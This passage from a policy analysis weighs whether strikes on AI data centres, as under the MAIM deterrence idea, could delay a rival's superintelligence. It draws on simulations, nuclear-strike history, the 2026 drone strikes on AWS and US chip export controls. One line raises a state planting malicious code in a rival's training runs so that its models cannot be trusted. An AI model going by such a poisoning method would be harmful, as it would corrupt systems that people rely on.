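These results explain why the author gives two headline figures that look inconsistent. The delay of one to five years is a rule of thumb for attacks in general, including early ones, while the finding that no attack delayed development by more than three years covers only attacks in the last year of development. The rule of thumb is loose, since the figures in the comment run from six months to seven and a half years.

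The lower figure matters more to a state deciding whether to rely on such a threat. If the state waits until it is sure that a rival is close to superintelligence, it should expect an attack to delay the rival by between six months and three years. For a longer delay, it has to act earlier, on a forecast. Abecassis of MIRI suggested something like this, moving the red line from AI research to chip manufacturing. The simulation supports the idea that this would be effective, but it cannot show that a government would fight over a factory that also makes chips for ordinary uses.

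### Giving the surviving chips to one project

After an attack, a government could limit the loss to its country's best AI project by seizing other chips for it. Most of the country's AI chips serve customers or belong to companies that are not in the lead. The simulation models this by transferring 90% of the surviving compute, and of everything built afterwards, to the leading company, which then stops serving customers and uses all its compute for research and training.

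Suppose the leading company holds a quarter of the country's AI chips and uses 37% of them to serve customers, which is the share the author assumes. That leaves about 16% of the national total for research and training. If an attack destroys 90% of all the chips in the country and the government transfers 90% of the rest to the company, it has 9% of the original total. Its research has lost less than half of its compute, while its rivals and customers have lost nearly all of theirs.

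If attacks also hit the chip supply, as in the table's third scenario, the company would be about 5 months behind its plan instead of 20. This agrees with the simulation, in which such a transfer almost cancels the effect of the combined attack.

The result is worse for the attacker if only the factories are hit. No installed chips are lost, so the transfer immediately gives the leading company nearly six times its previous compute for research and training. On the same assumptions, the company would stay ahead of its original plan for about 21 months, after which the shortage of new chips would put it behind. The paper's example is a Chinese blockade of Taiwan that alarms the US government into putting the country's chips in one project, which speeds up the AI development that China meant to slow down.

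How much a country gains from the transfer depends on how concentrated its chips already are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that a single company might own 10% to 40% of the world's data-centre AI chips. If the leading company held 10% of its country's chips, the transfer would more than make up for the loss of 90% of them. If it held 40%, the company would still lose almost two-thirds of its research compute.

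The simulation may overstate the benefit. The surviving chips would be of different types, in different places, and under contract to firms that would object. Training methods that tolerate slow links and mixed hardware would help, but moving the work would still take time. A company that stopped serving customers would also lose the income that pays for new data centres, so the government would have to pay for those as well.

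Moving a country's chips into one project is a good defence against strikes only if the government has not already done so. A government that feared falling behind might move them without being attacked, and the author thinks the same fears lead to both nationalisation and strikes. It would then have no idle reserve to draw on, and losing 90% of the country's chips would cut the project's supply by the same share.

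### How much research slows down

Most of the disagreement about late attacks is over how much AI research slows when it loses most of its chips. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* examines this with a modified version of the AI Futures Model. It compares a developer whose compute stays fixed with one whose compute falls to a tenth and then stays fixed. The second developer takes about six times as long to get from one capability level to the next, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times.

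The post also explains why a modeller can easily get the answer wrong. Many models calculate effective compute by multiplying all the training a developer has ever done by the efficiency of its current algorithms. If the modeller represents an attack by dividing past training by ten, the developer appears to lose models that it has already trained and saved, and the delay comes out too long. If past training stays as it was, every new algorithm improves it retroactively, as if the developer had known the algorithm years earlier, and the delay comes out too short. The post avoids both errors by applying efficiency only to the training done at the time:

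yearly gain in effective compute = (training operations per year) × (current efficiency)

An attack cuts the first term on the right and leaves past gains alone. Over time it also slows the growth of the second, because researchers can run fewer experiments. Suppose the loss of 90% of the compute divides research effort by *r*, and let β again measure how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Progress from one capability to the next then slows by a factor of

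*N* = (*r* × 10^β)^(1/(1 + β))

If *r* is 4 and β is 1, for example, *N* is the square root of 40, or about 6.3. If new ideas never get harder to find, β is zero and *N* equals *r*, so a developer can make up for most of its missing chips with better algorithms. If new ideas get harder to find very quickly, algorithms cannot help much and *N* approaches 10.

The estimate of *r* rests partly on a poll of AI researchers. The largest source of uncertainty is the current rate of software progress, which is in dispute. The post also treats all of a developer's training as one continuous run. If some capabilities required training a new model from scratch, the developer with fewer chips would fall further behind.

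The sixfold slowdown assumes that compute never recovers. One remaining year of work would then take six, which sounds much more damaging than the strike simulation's results. But in the earlier arithmetic, a country that loses only its installed chips regains its original compute in less than six months, so the slowdown does not last. Only an attack that also prevents the chips from being replaced could keep a developer at a tenth of its compute for years.

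The delay also depends heavily on how fast research was going before the attack. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a median guess that effective compute would grow a millionfold in the first year after a company fully automated its AI research. At that pace, a company that lost 90% of its chips, a tenfold loss, would make up the loss in two months if the attack did not slow its research. If the attack permanently slowed research sixfold, that first year's progress would take six years. The simulation's figures for late attacks, six months to three years, fall between these two results.

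### If AI does not speed up AI research

The paper's conclusion that no state can indefinitely deny superintelligence to others is conditional on an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. Without an explosion, attacks would be more effective, particularly late ones, because the victim could not make up a large loss with a few months of automated research.

Whitfill and colleagues model progress without such an explosion, with efficiency depending on the compute available for experiments. Suppose an attack cut a country's compute to a tenth of the planned level, and its compute then kept doubling every six months. The country would reach each planned level of compute 20 months late, and in their model its algorithms would eventually be 20 months late as well. For the delay to keep growing, the attacker would have to slow the growth of compute, not just lower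 its level.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* sets out an intermediate case. It uses a formula from economics that combines compute and researchers, each of which is less useful when the other is scarce:

pace of progress = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here *K* is compute and *L* is research labour, both measured relative to today, and the equal weights are an assumption. With ρ at −0.2, an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers using today's stock of chips could raise the pace of progress to at most about thirty times today's. If an attack left them with a tenth of the chips, the limit would fall to about three times. Even on this fairly pessimistic view of automated research, a laboratory with unlimited AI researchers would be slowed greatly by the attack but could still progress faster than today's laboratories do with all of their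 chips.

The simulation also treats each improvement in algorithmic efficiency as equally useful at every scale. The largest improvements that Gundlach and colleagues studied favoured big training runs. If future ones do too, a country with few surviving chips would gain less from them than the simulation assumes, and delays would be longer than simulated.

### Whether anyone would keep building

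All of the simulated delays are calculated on the assumption that the victim keeps financing construction as planned, whatever happens to its data centres. The author concedes that private investors and insurers would be reluctant to pay for buildings that a foreign power had shown it would destroy. A government might take over the funding if it thought the sites important enough, but it would need time to decide and find the money.

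An interruption in construction adds its full length to the delay. In the earlier example, if construction stopped for a year after the attack and then resumed where it had left off in the plan, the country would be twelve months further behind at every later date.

Investors might be cautious even without an attack. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, they are likely to prefer increasing AI investment about tenfold at a time and checking the returns before each new increase, while projects take longer and longer to build. An attack just before investors commit to the next increase could put it off altogether. Slower construction also means that each destroyed chip causes a longer delay, as the example of yearly doubling shows.

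The government might also back down after an attack, which Delaney considers somewhat more likely than not. The simulation instead assumes that it keeps racing, which is the hardest case for the attacker.

### Whether the attack would succeed, and against what

The simulation assumes that a certain percentage of a country's compute has been destroyed and estimates the resulting delay, regardless of how hard it would be to destroy that much. The author expects a delay of several years to require attacks on several dozen sites, many with more than one building, on the territory of a nuclear power. The delay would be shorter than the simulation suggests if some attacks failed or if the victim had hidden or dispersed its chips beforehand.

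The author considers such an attack very hard for the United States and almost infeasible for China, which would have more compute to destroy and has forces less able to operate far from home. China's own AI industry also depends on many of the same chips as America's, so attacking the American supply would damage both. If the United States then retaliated in kind, China would end up further behind than before. This is a problem for MAIM, because the country that is behind in AI has more reason to attack but is less able to do so.

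Other assumptions may lead the simulation to understate the delay. It counts only losses of compute, but an AI project also needs electricity, trained staff, data and trustworthy software. Attacks on these could make the delay longer, though many would harm more civilians and carry a greater risk of escalation. Some might not need explosives. For example, Delaney suggests that China could plant malicious code in American training runs, or just claim that it had. Developers might then finish a powerful model on time but be unable to trust it with military work, a delay that can't be measured by counting surviving chips.

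The author also doubts that a delay achieved by bombing would be as useful as one achieved by agreement. The attacked state would probably move its AI projects into protected sites under military control, and would have a new reason to build systems that could defeat the attacker. Its researchers might spend less of the extra time on safety than in peacetime. If the state still reached superintelligence, it would have good reason to treat the attacker as an enemy.

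### Lesser threats

The author leaves open the possibility that deterrence could work. Cyberattacks alone might be enough to keep a state from automating its AI research, and national leaders might back down at the prospect of sanctions or economic collapse. Nobody has modelled how much delay these measures would cause, so governments cannot yet be confident in them. The author wants researchers to study them and states to adopt those that would not make later negotiations over AI much harder.

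Cyberattacks in particular are open to doubt. The author points out that an attack on critical infrastructure usually reveals the flaw it exploited, which the victim then repairs. After a few serious incidents, companies might disconnect their most important clusters from outside networks and screen their staff properly. A state could therefore use up its best methods on small delays and have fewer left when it most needed them.

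A state might be able to repeat smaller attacks without starting a war, which gives them one advantage over the strikes in the simulation. Close to the end of a project, several interruptions of a few weeks each could together delay the developer by six months, as long as the delay from the most severe simulated attack at that stage.

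## What past strikes on nuclear sites and data centres achieved

No state is known to have bombed a data centre to stop a rival from training an AI model, so nobody has tested the simulated delays directly. The closest evidence comes from attacks on nuclear programmes, which, like frontier AI development, depend on a few expensive sites. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which a state targeted the nuclear sites of a country without nuclear weapons. In one well-documented recent case involving data centres, Iranian drones hit several of Amazon's in March 2026.

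| Attack | What it destroyed | Recovery | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak, Iraq, 1981 | A reactor that had not yet started up | Iraq never rebuilt it | Iraq began a covert weapons programme and was close to a bomb ten years later |
| Al-Kibar, Syria, 2007 | A reactor that had not yet started up | Syria never rebuilt it | No known restart |
| Stuxnet, Iran, 2009–10 | About a ninth of the centrifuges at one plant | Less than a year | Enrichment grew |
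| Iran, June 2025 | All three enrichment plants known to be working | Unknown, because inspectors have no access | Iran kept its uranium and moved equipment underground |
| Amazon, UAE and Bahrain, March 2026 | Several data centres, some beyond repair | Incomplete after six months | Most customers moved to other regions |

### Osirak

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France had supplied to Iraq. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium, one of two materials that can fuel a nuclear bomb. The other is highly enriched uranium, which a state makes by concentrating the rare form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction.

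In *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, Reiter doubts that Israel's raid on Iraq's Osiraq reactor was the reason Iraq still had no bomb when it went to war with the United States in 1991. Many people credit the raid for this and regard it as the model of a successful preventive strike. One of Reiter's reasons for doubt is that the reactor was poorly equipped to make plutonium. If so, Israel destroyed a site that would have been little use for a weapon.

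Using new Iraqi sources, the political scientist Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* that the attack prompted Iraq to start a covert weapons programme, which it had not had before. Having lost the reactor, Iraq had to enrich uranium instead, which was harder and took longer. The programme was extremely inefficient, but ten years later it had brought Iraq to the threshold of a bomb. According to The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, the programme's size surprised the United Nations inspectors who arrived after the 1991 war.

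The same article quotes Amos Yadlin, who disagrees and thinks neither Iraq nor Syria ever fully resumed its programme. Yadlin flew in the Osirak raid and later ran Israeli military intelligence, so he knows the subject well but is hardly neutral. He is right about the reactor, which Iraq never replaced, but his claim is hard to reconcile with Iraq's enrichment programme. We also can't be sure what Iraq would have done if Israel had not bombed the reactor. Saddam Hussein might have wanted a bomb eventually anyway, and scientists who describe their early work as peaceful have reasons to do so.

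The bombing of Osirak did not end Iraq's nuclear effort. The effort ended because Iraq was defeated in 1991 and foreign inspectors then spent years finding and destroying the equipment. The bombing also shows the risk of attacking the most visible part of a programme. Iraq replaced a reactor that foreigners could watch with enrichment work that they mostly failed to notice. An AI developer that lost a giant data centre might similarly switch to many smaller ones.

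### Syria's reactor

The most successful strike among the nuclear cases here came in September 2007, when Israel bombed a reactor at al-Kibar in eastern Syria. American officials said North Korea had helped build it. Syria denied that it was a reactor, cleared away the ruins and did not rebuild it. Chellaney (2025) writes in *Israel's preemptive war could finally push Iran to go nuclear* that the raid delayed Syria's nuclear ambitions without eliminating them. Syria may have kept its ambitions, but with no reactor and no known enrichment plant it could do little to pursue them.

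It probably helped that Syria had relied on a foreign supplier and could not easily build another reactor alone. It probably also helped that Israel did not admit to the raid until 2018, which made it easier for the Syrian government to avoid retaliating. Syria was in a civil war from 2011, so the absence of a new reactor after that date is weak evidence of the bombing's effect.

An AI project that ran on imported chips and could not buy more would be in a position like Syria's. The United States and China depend much less on foreign suppliers, although American developers rely heavily on chips made in Taiwan.

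### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, attacked Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant used centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin uranium gas at high speed to separate its lighter and heavier forms. The worm changed the speed of the rotors until the machines broke, while showing the operators normal readings. Proponents of MAIM treat it as a model for covertly sabotaging AI projects.

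The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated in 2010 that Stuxnet had destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz. Iran replaced them within months, and its output of low-enriched uranium rose over the same year. The programme did not shrink, but the attack may have slowed its expansion and did give Iranian engineers reason to distrust their equipment.

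If an AI developer lost 11% of its chips while its algorithms became three times as efficient each year, it would make up the loss in less than six weeks. An attacker would therefore have to do much more damage than Stuxnet did, or attack repeatedly. Repeating the attack is difficult because a worm stops working once the victim understands it. Security researchers identified Stuxnet in 2010 and published detailed accounts of how it worked.

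The deception might also be harder to reproduce in AI. The operators at Natanz relied on readings that the worm falsified, whereas AI developers can test the model itself and return to a saved version.

### How far the June 2025 strikes set Iran back

On 13 June 2025 Israel began a twelve-day bombing campaign against Iran, which the United States joined. Together they destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, at Natanz and Fordow. President Trump said the programme had been "completely and fully obliterated". In an early report, the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that the strikes had set it back only a few months (Price, Jalonick and colleagues, Associated Press, 2025). In July a Pentagon spokesman put the setback at one to two years.

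Slattery, Landay and Banco gave the fullest account of the intelligence in a Reuters report in May 2026. Before the strikes, American agencies thought Iran could build a bomb in about three to six months. Afterwards, they thought it would need nine months to a year. By these estimates, the attacks added three to nine months, or about six months comparing the midpoints.

Destroying every known plant could gain so little time because Iran had already done most of the enrichment work. It had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, and going from there to weapons grade takes far less effort than getting to 60% did. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations nuclear watchdog, considers the stock enough for ten bombs if Iran enriches it further. The agency believes about half was in tunnels at Isfahan but cannot confirm it. Eric Brewer, who used to lead American intelligence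 assessments of the programme, told Slattery and colleagues that, as far as anyone knew, Iran still had all of its nuclear material, probably too deep underground for American bombs to reach.

These estimates measure how long Iran would take to build a bomb once it decided to, not when it will have one. In May 2026, more than ten months after the strikes, the estimate was still nine months to a year, so Iran had presumably not started, or could not. But Just Security's *Israeli Strikes Risk Driving Iran Toward Nuclear Weapons* points out that American intelligence had judged before the strikes that Iran was not building a weapon. The fact that Iran still has no known bomb is therefore weak evidence that the bombing prevented one.

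Slattery and colleagues also mention reasons to think the damage was greater than estimated. Israel killed several of Iran's leading nuclear scientists, and David Albright, a former inspector, thinks this makes it much less certain that an Iranian bomb would work. Albright accepts that attacks can't destroy knowledge, but he thinks they can destroy practical know-how. Some American officials add that Iran has lost many of the air defences that would protect its sites if it rushed to build a weapon.

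### Iran after the bombing

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026, eight months after the first campaign ended. Trump's reasons included preventing an Iranian bomb, but two months of fighting did not change the intelligence estimate. Most American attacks targeted Iran's conventional forces and leaders, and analysts told Slattery and colleagues that the attackers may have had few major nuclear targets left that they could destroy easily and safely. A second round of strikes on AI infrastructure might run into the same problem, since the owner would have had time to hide or scatter whatever survived the first.

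The fighting paused in April, and in June the two governments agreed on a memorandum under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). Both sides broke the agreement within weeks. During new American strikes in July, US intelligence analysts concluded that bombing was unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026). The governments were talking again by November, but International Business Times' *Iran says its enriched uranium will stay in the country* (2026) reported that Iran refused to send the uranium abroad.

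Meanwhile, Iran moved equipment out of reach. Ynet's *Iran’s Mojtaba Khamenei pursuing nuclear warhead, US intelligence says* (2026) relays a report that Iran had gathered centrifuges inside Pickaxe Mountain, a fortified underground complex near Natanz. According to Al-Monitor's *Iran’s Pickaxe mountain tests limits of Trump’s military options* (2026), the Pentagon has hurried to test weapons that may penetrate deeper than the bombs it dropped in 2025.

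It is uncertain whether the attacks made Iran want a bomb more. American intelligence agencies believe that the new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, is much keener on nuclear weapons than his father was. But the officials who described this assessment warned that much of the evidence dates from before the 2026 war, so that evidence can't show that the war changed his mind.

It is much clearer that the strikes left outsiders knowing less. Iran has not let inspectors into any of the bombed sites since June 2025. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that inspectors visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr in the latest quarter. The day before the bombing began, Iran told the IAEA about another enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors planned to visit the next day. *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report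 says* (Reuters, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

This loss of access would be a serious problem for MAIM, which is meant to give way to an agreement that inspectors can verify. If an attacked state reacts as Iran did, carrying out the threat even once could shut inspectors out of the sites they would need to visit.

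### The wider record

The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a policy brief on the research, concludes that air strikes do not always achieve what their supporters claim. Strikes may halt a programme for a while, but they may also make the attacker feel safer than it is. A state with advanced nuclear capabilities may respond by intensifying its efforts or taking them underground. The cases above fit that pattern fairly well, since Syria had the least expertise of its own and gave up, while Iraq and Iran had more and carried on.

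There have been too few strikes to estimate their effect precisely. Governments also choose to attack programmes that worry them and that they think they can hit. Those programmes might have advanced faster than others if they had not been attacked, so simply comparing them with programmes in countries that were not bombed would be misleading.

Governments have sometimes carried out such threats. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps collected every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. The prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter attackers. States were more likely to attack if they thought the other state might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. This supports the view that a government might attack if it feared a rival's superintelligence,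 although it would first have to believe superintelligence was close.

### Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

In early March 2026, Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), announced that drones had "directly struck" two of its facilities in the United Arab Emirates and that a strike nearby had damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility, citing Amazon's support for the American military. The attacks damaged buildings and cut off power, and AWS said that water from firefighting caused further damage (Fortune, 2026).

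AWS divides each region into several zones, with separate power supplies and enough distance between them that an ordinary accident should not disable two. A service running in two zones can normally survive the loss of one. In Bahrain, though, the damage covered several zones and exceeded what the system was designed to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) also attributes the failure of the usual backup arrangements to the simultaneous damage.

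The expected repair time kept growing. On 3 March AWS reported progress in the UAE. On 30 April it confirmed that neither region could support customers' applications, and Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026) estimated that full recovery would take nearly half a year. In mid-September AWS said it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE zones. It was replacing the damaged infrastructure but gave no completion date.

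Most customers recovered much sooner than the buildings did. AWS had urged them from the start to move to other regions. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) quotes the company's statement that most had done so by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach. Amazon as a whole barely slowed down. It planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure, and had announced a $6 billion data centre campus in Louisiana a few weeks earlier.

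The case supports both sides of the argument about AI. A few drones put large commercial data centres out of action for more than six months, which suggests that even a fairly weak state could do costly damage to an exposed site. But the sites' work continued elsewhere, and the owner kept building in places the drones could not reach. An attack on every major AI site in a country would leave fewer such places.

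A frontier developer would also find it harder to move its work than most of Amazon's customers did. A bank or an online shop needs only a small part of a cloud region, but a frontier training run needs a large number of specialised chips, and few companies keep that many idle. Justin Copie, who runs a company that works with AWS, told Haranas that computing capacity for AI was already scarce. The developer could resume on whatever chips it had elsewhere, but more slowly.

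Gulf governments might respond by protecting new sites better. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the UAE is considering putting data centres underground. Supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) expect this to be too slow and costly for frontier AI sites.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds for AI

A frontier data centre, like a reactor or an enrichment plant, is expensive, slow to build and hard to hide. Attacking any of these leaves most of the owner's knowledge intact. AI knowledge is probably even harder to destroy than Iran's nuclear knowledge, because several companies hold it, thousands of people work in the field and much of the research is public.

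In 2026 American officials considered sending troops into the tunnels at Isfahan to seize Iran's enriched uranium. The operation would have been dangerous, but if the troops had found all 440 kilograms, Iran would have had to replace them by enriching uranium that was much further from weapons grade. Unlike uranium, a finished AI model can be copied, so soldiers who seized a set of model weights could never be sure that they had the only one. But a developer that stored its model in one place for fear of theft could lose it in the same way that AWS customers lost data they had kept only in Bahrain or only in one zone in the UAE.

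The material needed for a bomb also stays roughly constant, while the compute needed for a given AI capability falls. By the IAEA's estimate, a bomb takes about 44 kilograms of Iran's stock, and it will still take about that much in ten years. If the requirement fell by two-thirds each year, as the compute requirement does on the assumption used above, the same stock would go from being enough for 10 bombs to 30 after one year and 90 after two. Iraq still had no bomb a decade after Osirak, whereas a decade at that rate would cut the compute needed to train a given model to about 1/59,000 of the starting amount.

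Delay may hurt an AI developer more than it hurt Iraq or Iran. A first bomb is valuable to a state even if others got theirs decades earlier, but a developer racing for superintelligence could lose everything by arriving a year after its rival. Hidden chips also become outdated as faster ones appear, while hidden uranium keeps its value. A strike that would count as a failure against a nuclear programme might therefore decide an AI race if the attacker kept developing AI itself, though the frontier would still advance.

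The largest difference is that Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. In 1969 the Soviet Union considered striking the nuclear sites of China, which had tested its first bomb five years earlier, and decided against it. Ukraine's drone attacks on Yandex in October 2026 show that a state can hit data centres in a nuclear-armed country without provoking a nuclear response. But Ukraine was already fighting Russia for its survival, and an internet company's three sites are a much smaller loss than the dozens an attacker would have to destroy to set American or Chinese AI back by years.

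## Chip export controls on China

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep the most advanced AI chips out of China through export controls rather than attacks. These controls are the longest real test of denying compute to a capable rival. Four years on, China has about a seventh of the AI compute that the United States has, but its best models are about three to ten months behind the best American ones, depending on who measures.

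### The rules since 2022

The first rules required a licence to sell China the fastest chips, and Washington would refuse it by default (Pensalwar 2026, *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls*). Nvidia then designed the H800, an H100 with slower links to other chips, and sold it to China until the Commerce Department banned that too in October 2023. Nvidia replaced it with the much weaker H20. The Trump administration blocked H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer. In December 2025 it allowed sales of the far better H200 to approved Chinese buyers, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government.

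The latest regulation, which took effect on 19 November 2026, tightened the rules again by requiring licences for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it also covers chips in data centres anywhere that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. Separate rules restrict the memory and machinery that China needs to make its own chips.

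### How much compute China has

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's new AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report on the same research (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). China has about 18% of the chips, so its average chip is roughly half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. These estimates rely mainly on customs records, which can miss smuggled chips.

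*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026) examines Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. Cottier and Bye identified the cooling units in satellite images, used them to estimate how much power the computers could use, and worked out from Huawei's sales figures which chips the buildings probably hold. They concluded that the campus has computing power equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. This is 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest site by computing power.

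The 90% interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000, so careful observers of a well-known site can only estimate its capacity to within a factor of about four. Rivals that set a red line at a certain number of chips would face the same uncertainty.

China has plenty of buildings and electricity but lacks good AI chips. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 24 gigawatts of data centres of all kinds in China, compared with 56 in the United States. China therefore has 43% as much data-centre capacity as the United States, but only about 14% as much AI compute.

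Even so, it has enough for large training runs. At the chip speed assumed in the earlier examples, Horinger could repeat Grok 4's training run in about six months, while Colossus 2 would need less than two weeks.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Most measurements compare open-weight models, the best of which are now Chinese, with the best closed American models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a combined index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November 2026. The lag grows daily until a better open-weight model appears, and by 3 December it was 93 days. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release in January 2025.

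Other measurements give longer lags. On Epoch AI's own index, the lag has averaged four months since January 2026. In cybersecurity, the best open-weight model in October 2026 was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that it scored about as well as the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. That gap may have been shrinking. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the institute's July estimate as four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

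The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models lagged by four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so the private figure is probably closer to the difference users would notice.

None of these figures compares the two countries exactly. Some Chinese companies keep models closed, which could make the true lag shorter. Raschka points out that American companies also have unreleased models, which would make it longer. Dan Wang, writing in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts the American lead at six to nine months.

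### Why a large gap in chips is a short gap in time

Much of the explanation is that effective compute at the frontier grows so fast that even a large shortage amounts to a short delay. Genewein and colleagues estimate that it grows tenfold a year. At that rate, a developer with a seventh of the leader's compute and equally good methods would be where the leader was about ten months ago (log 7 / log 10 ≈ 0.85 years).

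Most of the measured lags are shorter than that, so Chinese developers seem to be making up part of the shortage in other ways. The table shows how much they would have to make up.

| Measured lag | Gap in effective compute | Part of the sevenfold shortage made up by other means |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8-fold | 3.9-fold |
| 6 months | 3.2-fold | 2.2-fold |
| 9 months | 5.6-fold | 1.2-fold |

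If Raschka's figure is right, other advantages are worth almost as much as quadrupling China's chips. They account for little if the private benchmarks are right instead. The calculation also assumes that the leading Chinese developer has a seventh of the leading American developer's compute. That may be wrong, because countries divide their chips among companies differently.

### DeepSeek's savings

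DeepSeek is the best-documented example of a developer saving compute. Much of its V3 model, released in December 2024, consists of small specialised parts called experts. The model sends each token to only a few of them, so it uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token. Training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, and V3 beat that model on most of the tests in DeepSeek's technical report.

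DeepSeek also did most of the multiplication with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which halves the memory used per number. Another technique, multi-head latent attention, compresses a model's record of the text it has already read. In V3's predecessor, this record took up 93% less memory than in an older DeepSeek model, so each chip could serve more users.

Some of DeepSeek's engineering was a direct response to the controls. The H800's links to neighbouring chips ran at less than half the speed of the H100's, so DeepSeek arranged the work so that chips exchanged data while they were calculating, and set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication. The final training run used 2,048 H800s for less than two months. DeepSeek put its cost at $5.6 million, assuming each chip rented for $2 an hour and excluding staff and earlier experiments.

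R1 followed in January 2025, and DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train it to reason. The usual method also trains a second model, often as large as the first, to evaluate the first one's progress. DeepSeek avoided the second model by having R1 attempt each problem several times and comparing each attempt with the group's average. Later in 2025, DeepSeek also reduced the computation needed to process long documents by having the model use only the most relevant earlier tokens.

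These savings are real, but they are weaker evidence against export controls than many people thought. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800 chips, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023, so the model partly shows how little the first rules withheld. DeepSeek also published its methods, and American developers can use them on many more chips. The methods help Chinese developers reach a given level of capability sooner, but they do not help them catch up with American developers who use the same methods.

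### Learning from the leader

Chinese developers have also benefited from American research, such as Google's papers on the transformer and Chinchilla. American companies have since become more secretive, but other developers can still learn what is possible from their products. When OpenAI introduced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it hid the model's full reasoning but said it had used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. It may already have been working on the idea, so it is unclear how much time OpenAI's announcement saved.

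A developer can also train its model on a rival's answers. DeepSeek's paper on R1 compares this method, called distillation, with reinforcement learning. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained by reinforcement learning solved 47% of the problems from a mathematics competition. The same base model solved 73% after training on R1's answers instead, and that training needed much less compute. The comparison covers only one small model and a narrow set of skills.

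In an opinion article, Pensalwar accuses Chinese laboratories of taking capabilities from American models "through theft by deception". Outsiders cannot tell how much of the performance of Kimi or any other Chinese model came from copying.

### Smuggled, rented and Chinese-made chips

Chinese developers have also had more compute than the export controls were meant to allow. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, considers smuggling a possible explanation for the difference. $3 billion would buy 75,000 chips if each chip and its share of a server cost $40,000. If those were H100s, they would have almost as much computing power as Horinger. Pensalwar puts the total that got past the controls at $10 billion.

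Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad, so those chips never had to enter China. The best-known case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips and whose main customer was the Chinese company Alibaba (Chris McGuire, *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Council on Foreign Relations, 2026). In December 2026, senators asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, how many chips Megaspeed had received. He did not give a number, and said he had not known at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. Chips rented in Singapore count towards Singapore's total, so China's 10% share understates what its developers can use. The November 2026 rule targets such rentals, but it is too recent to have had a measurable effect.

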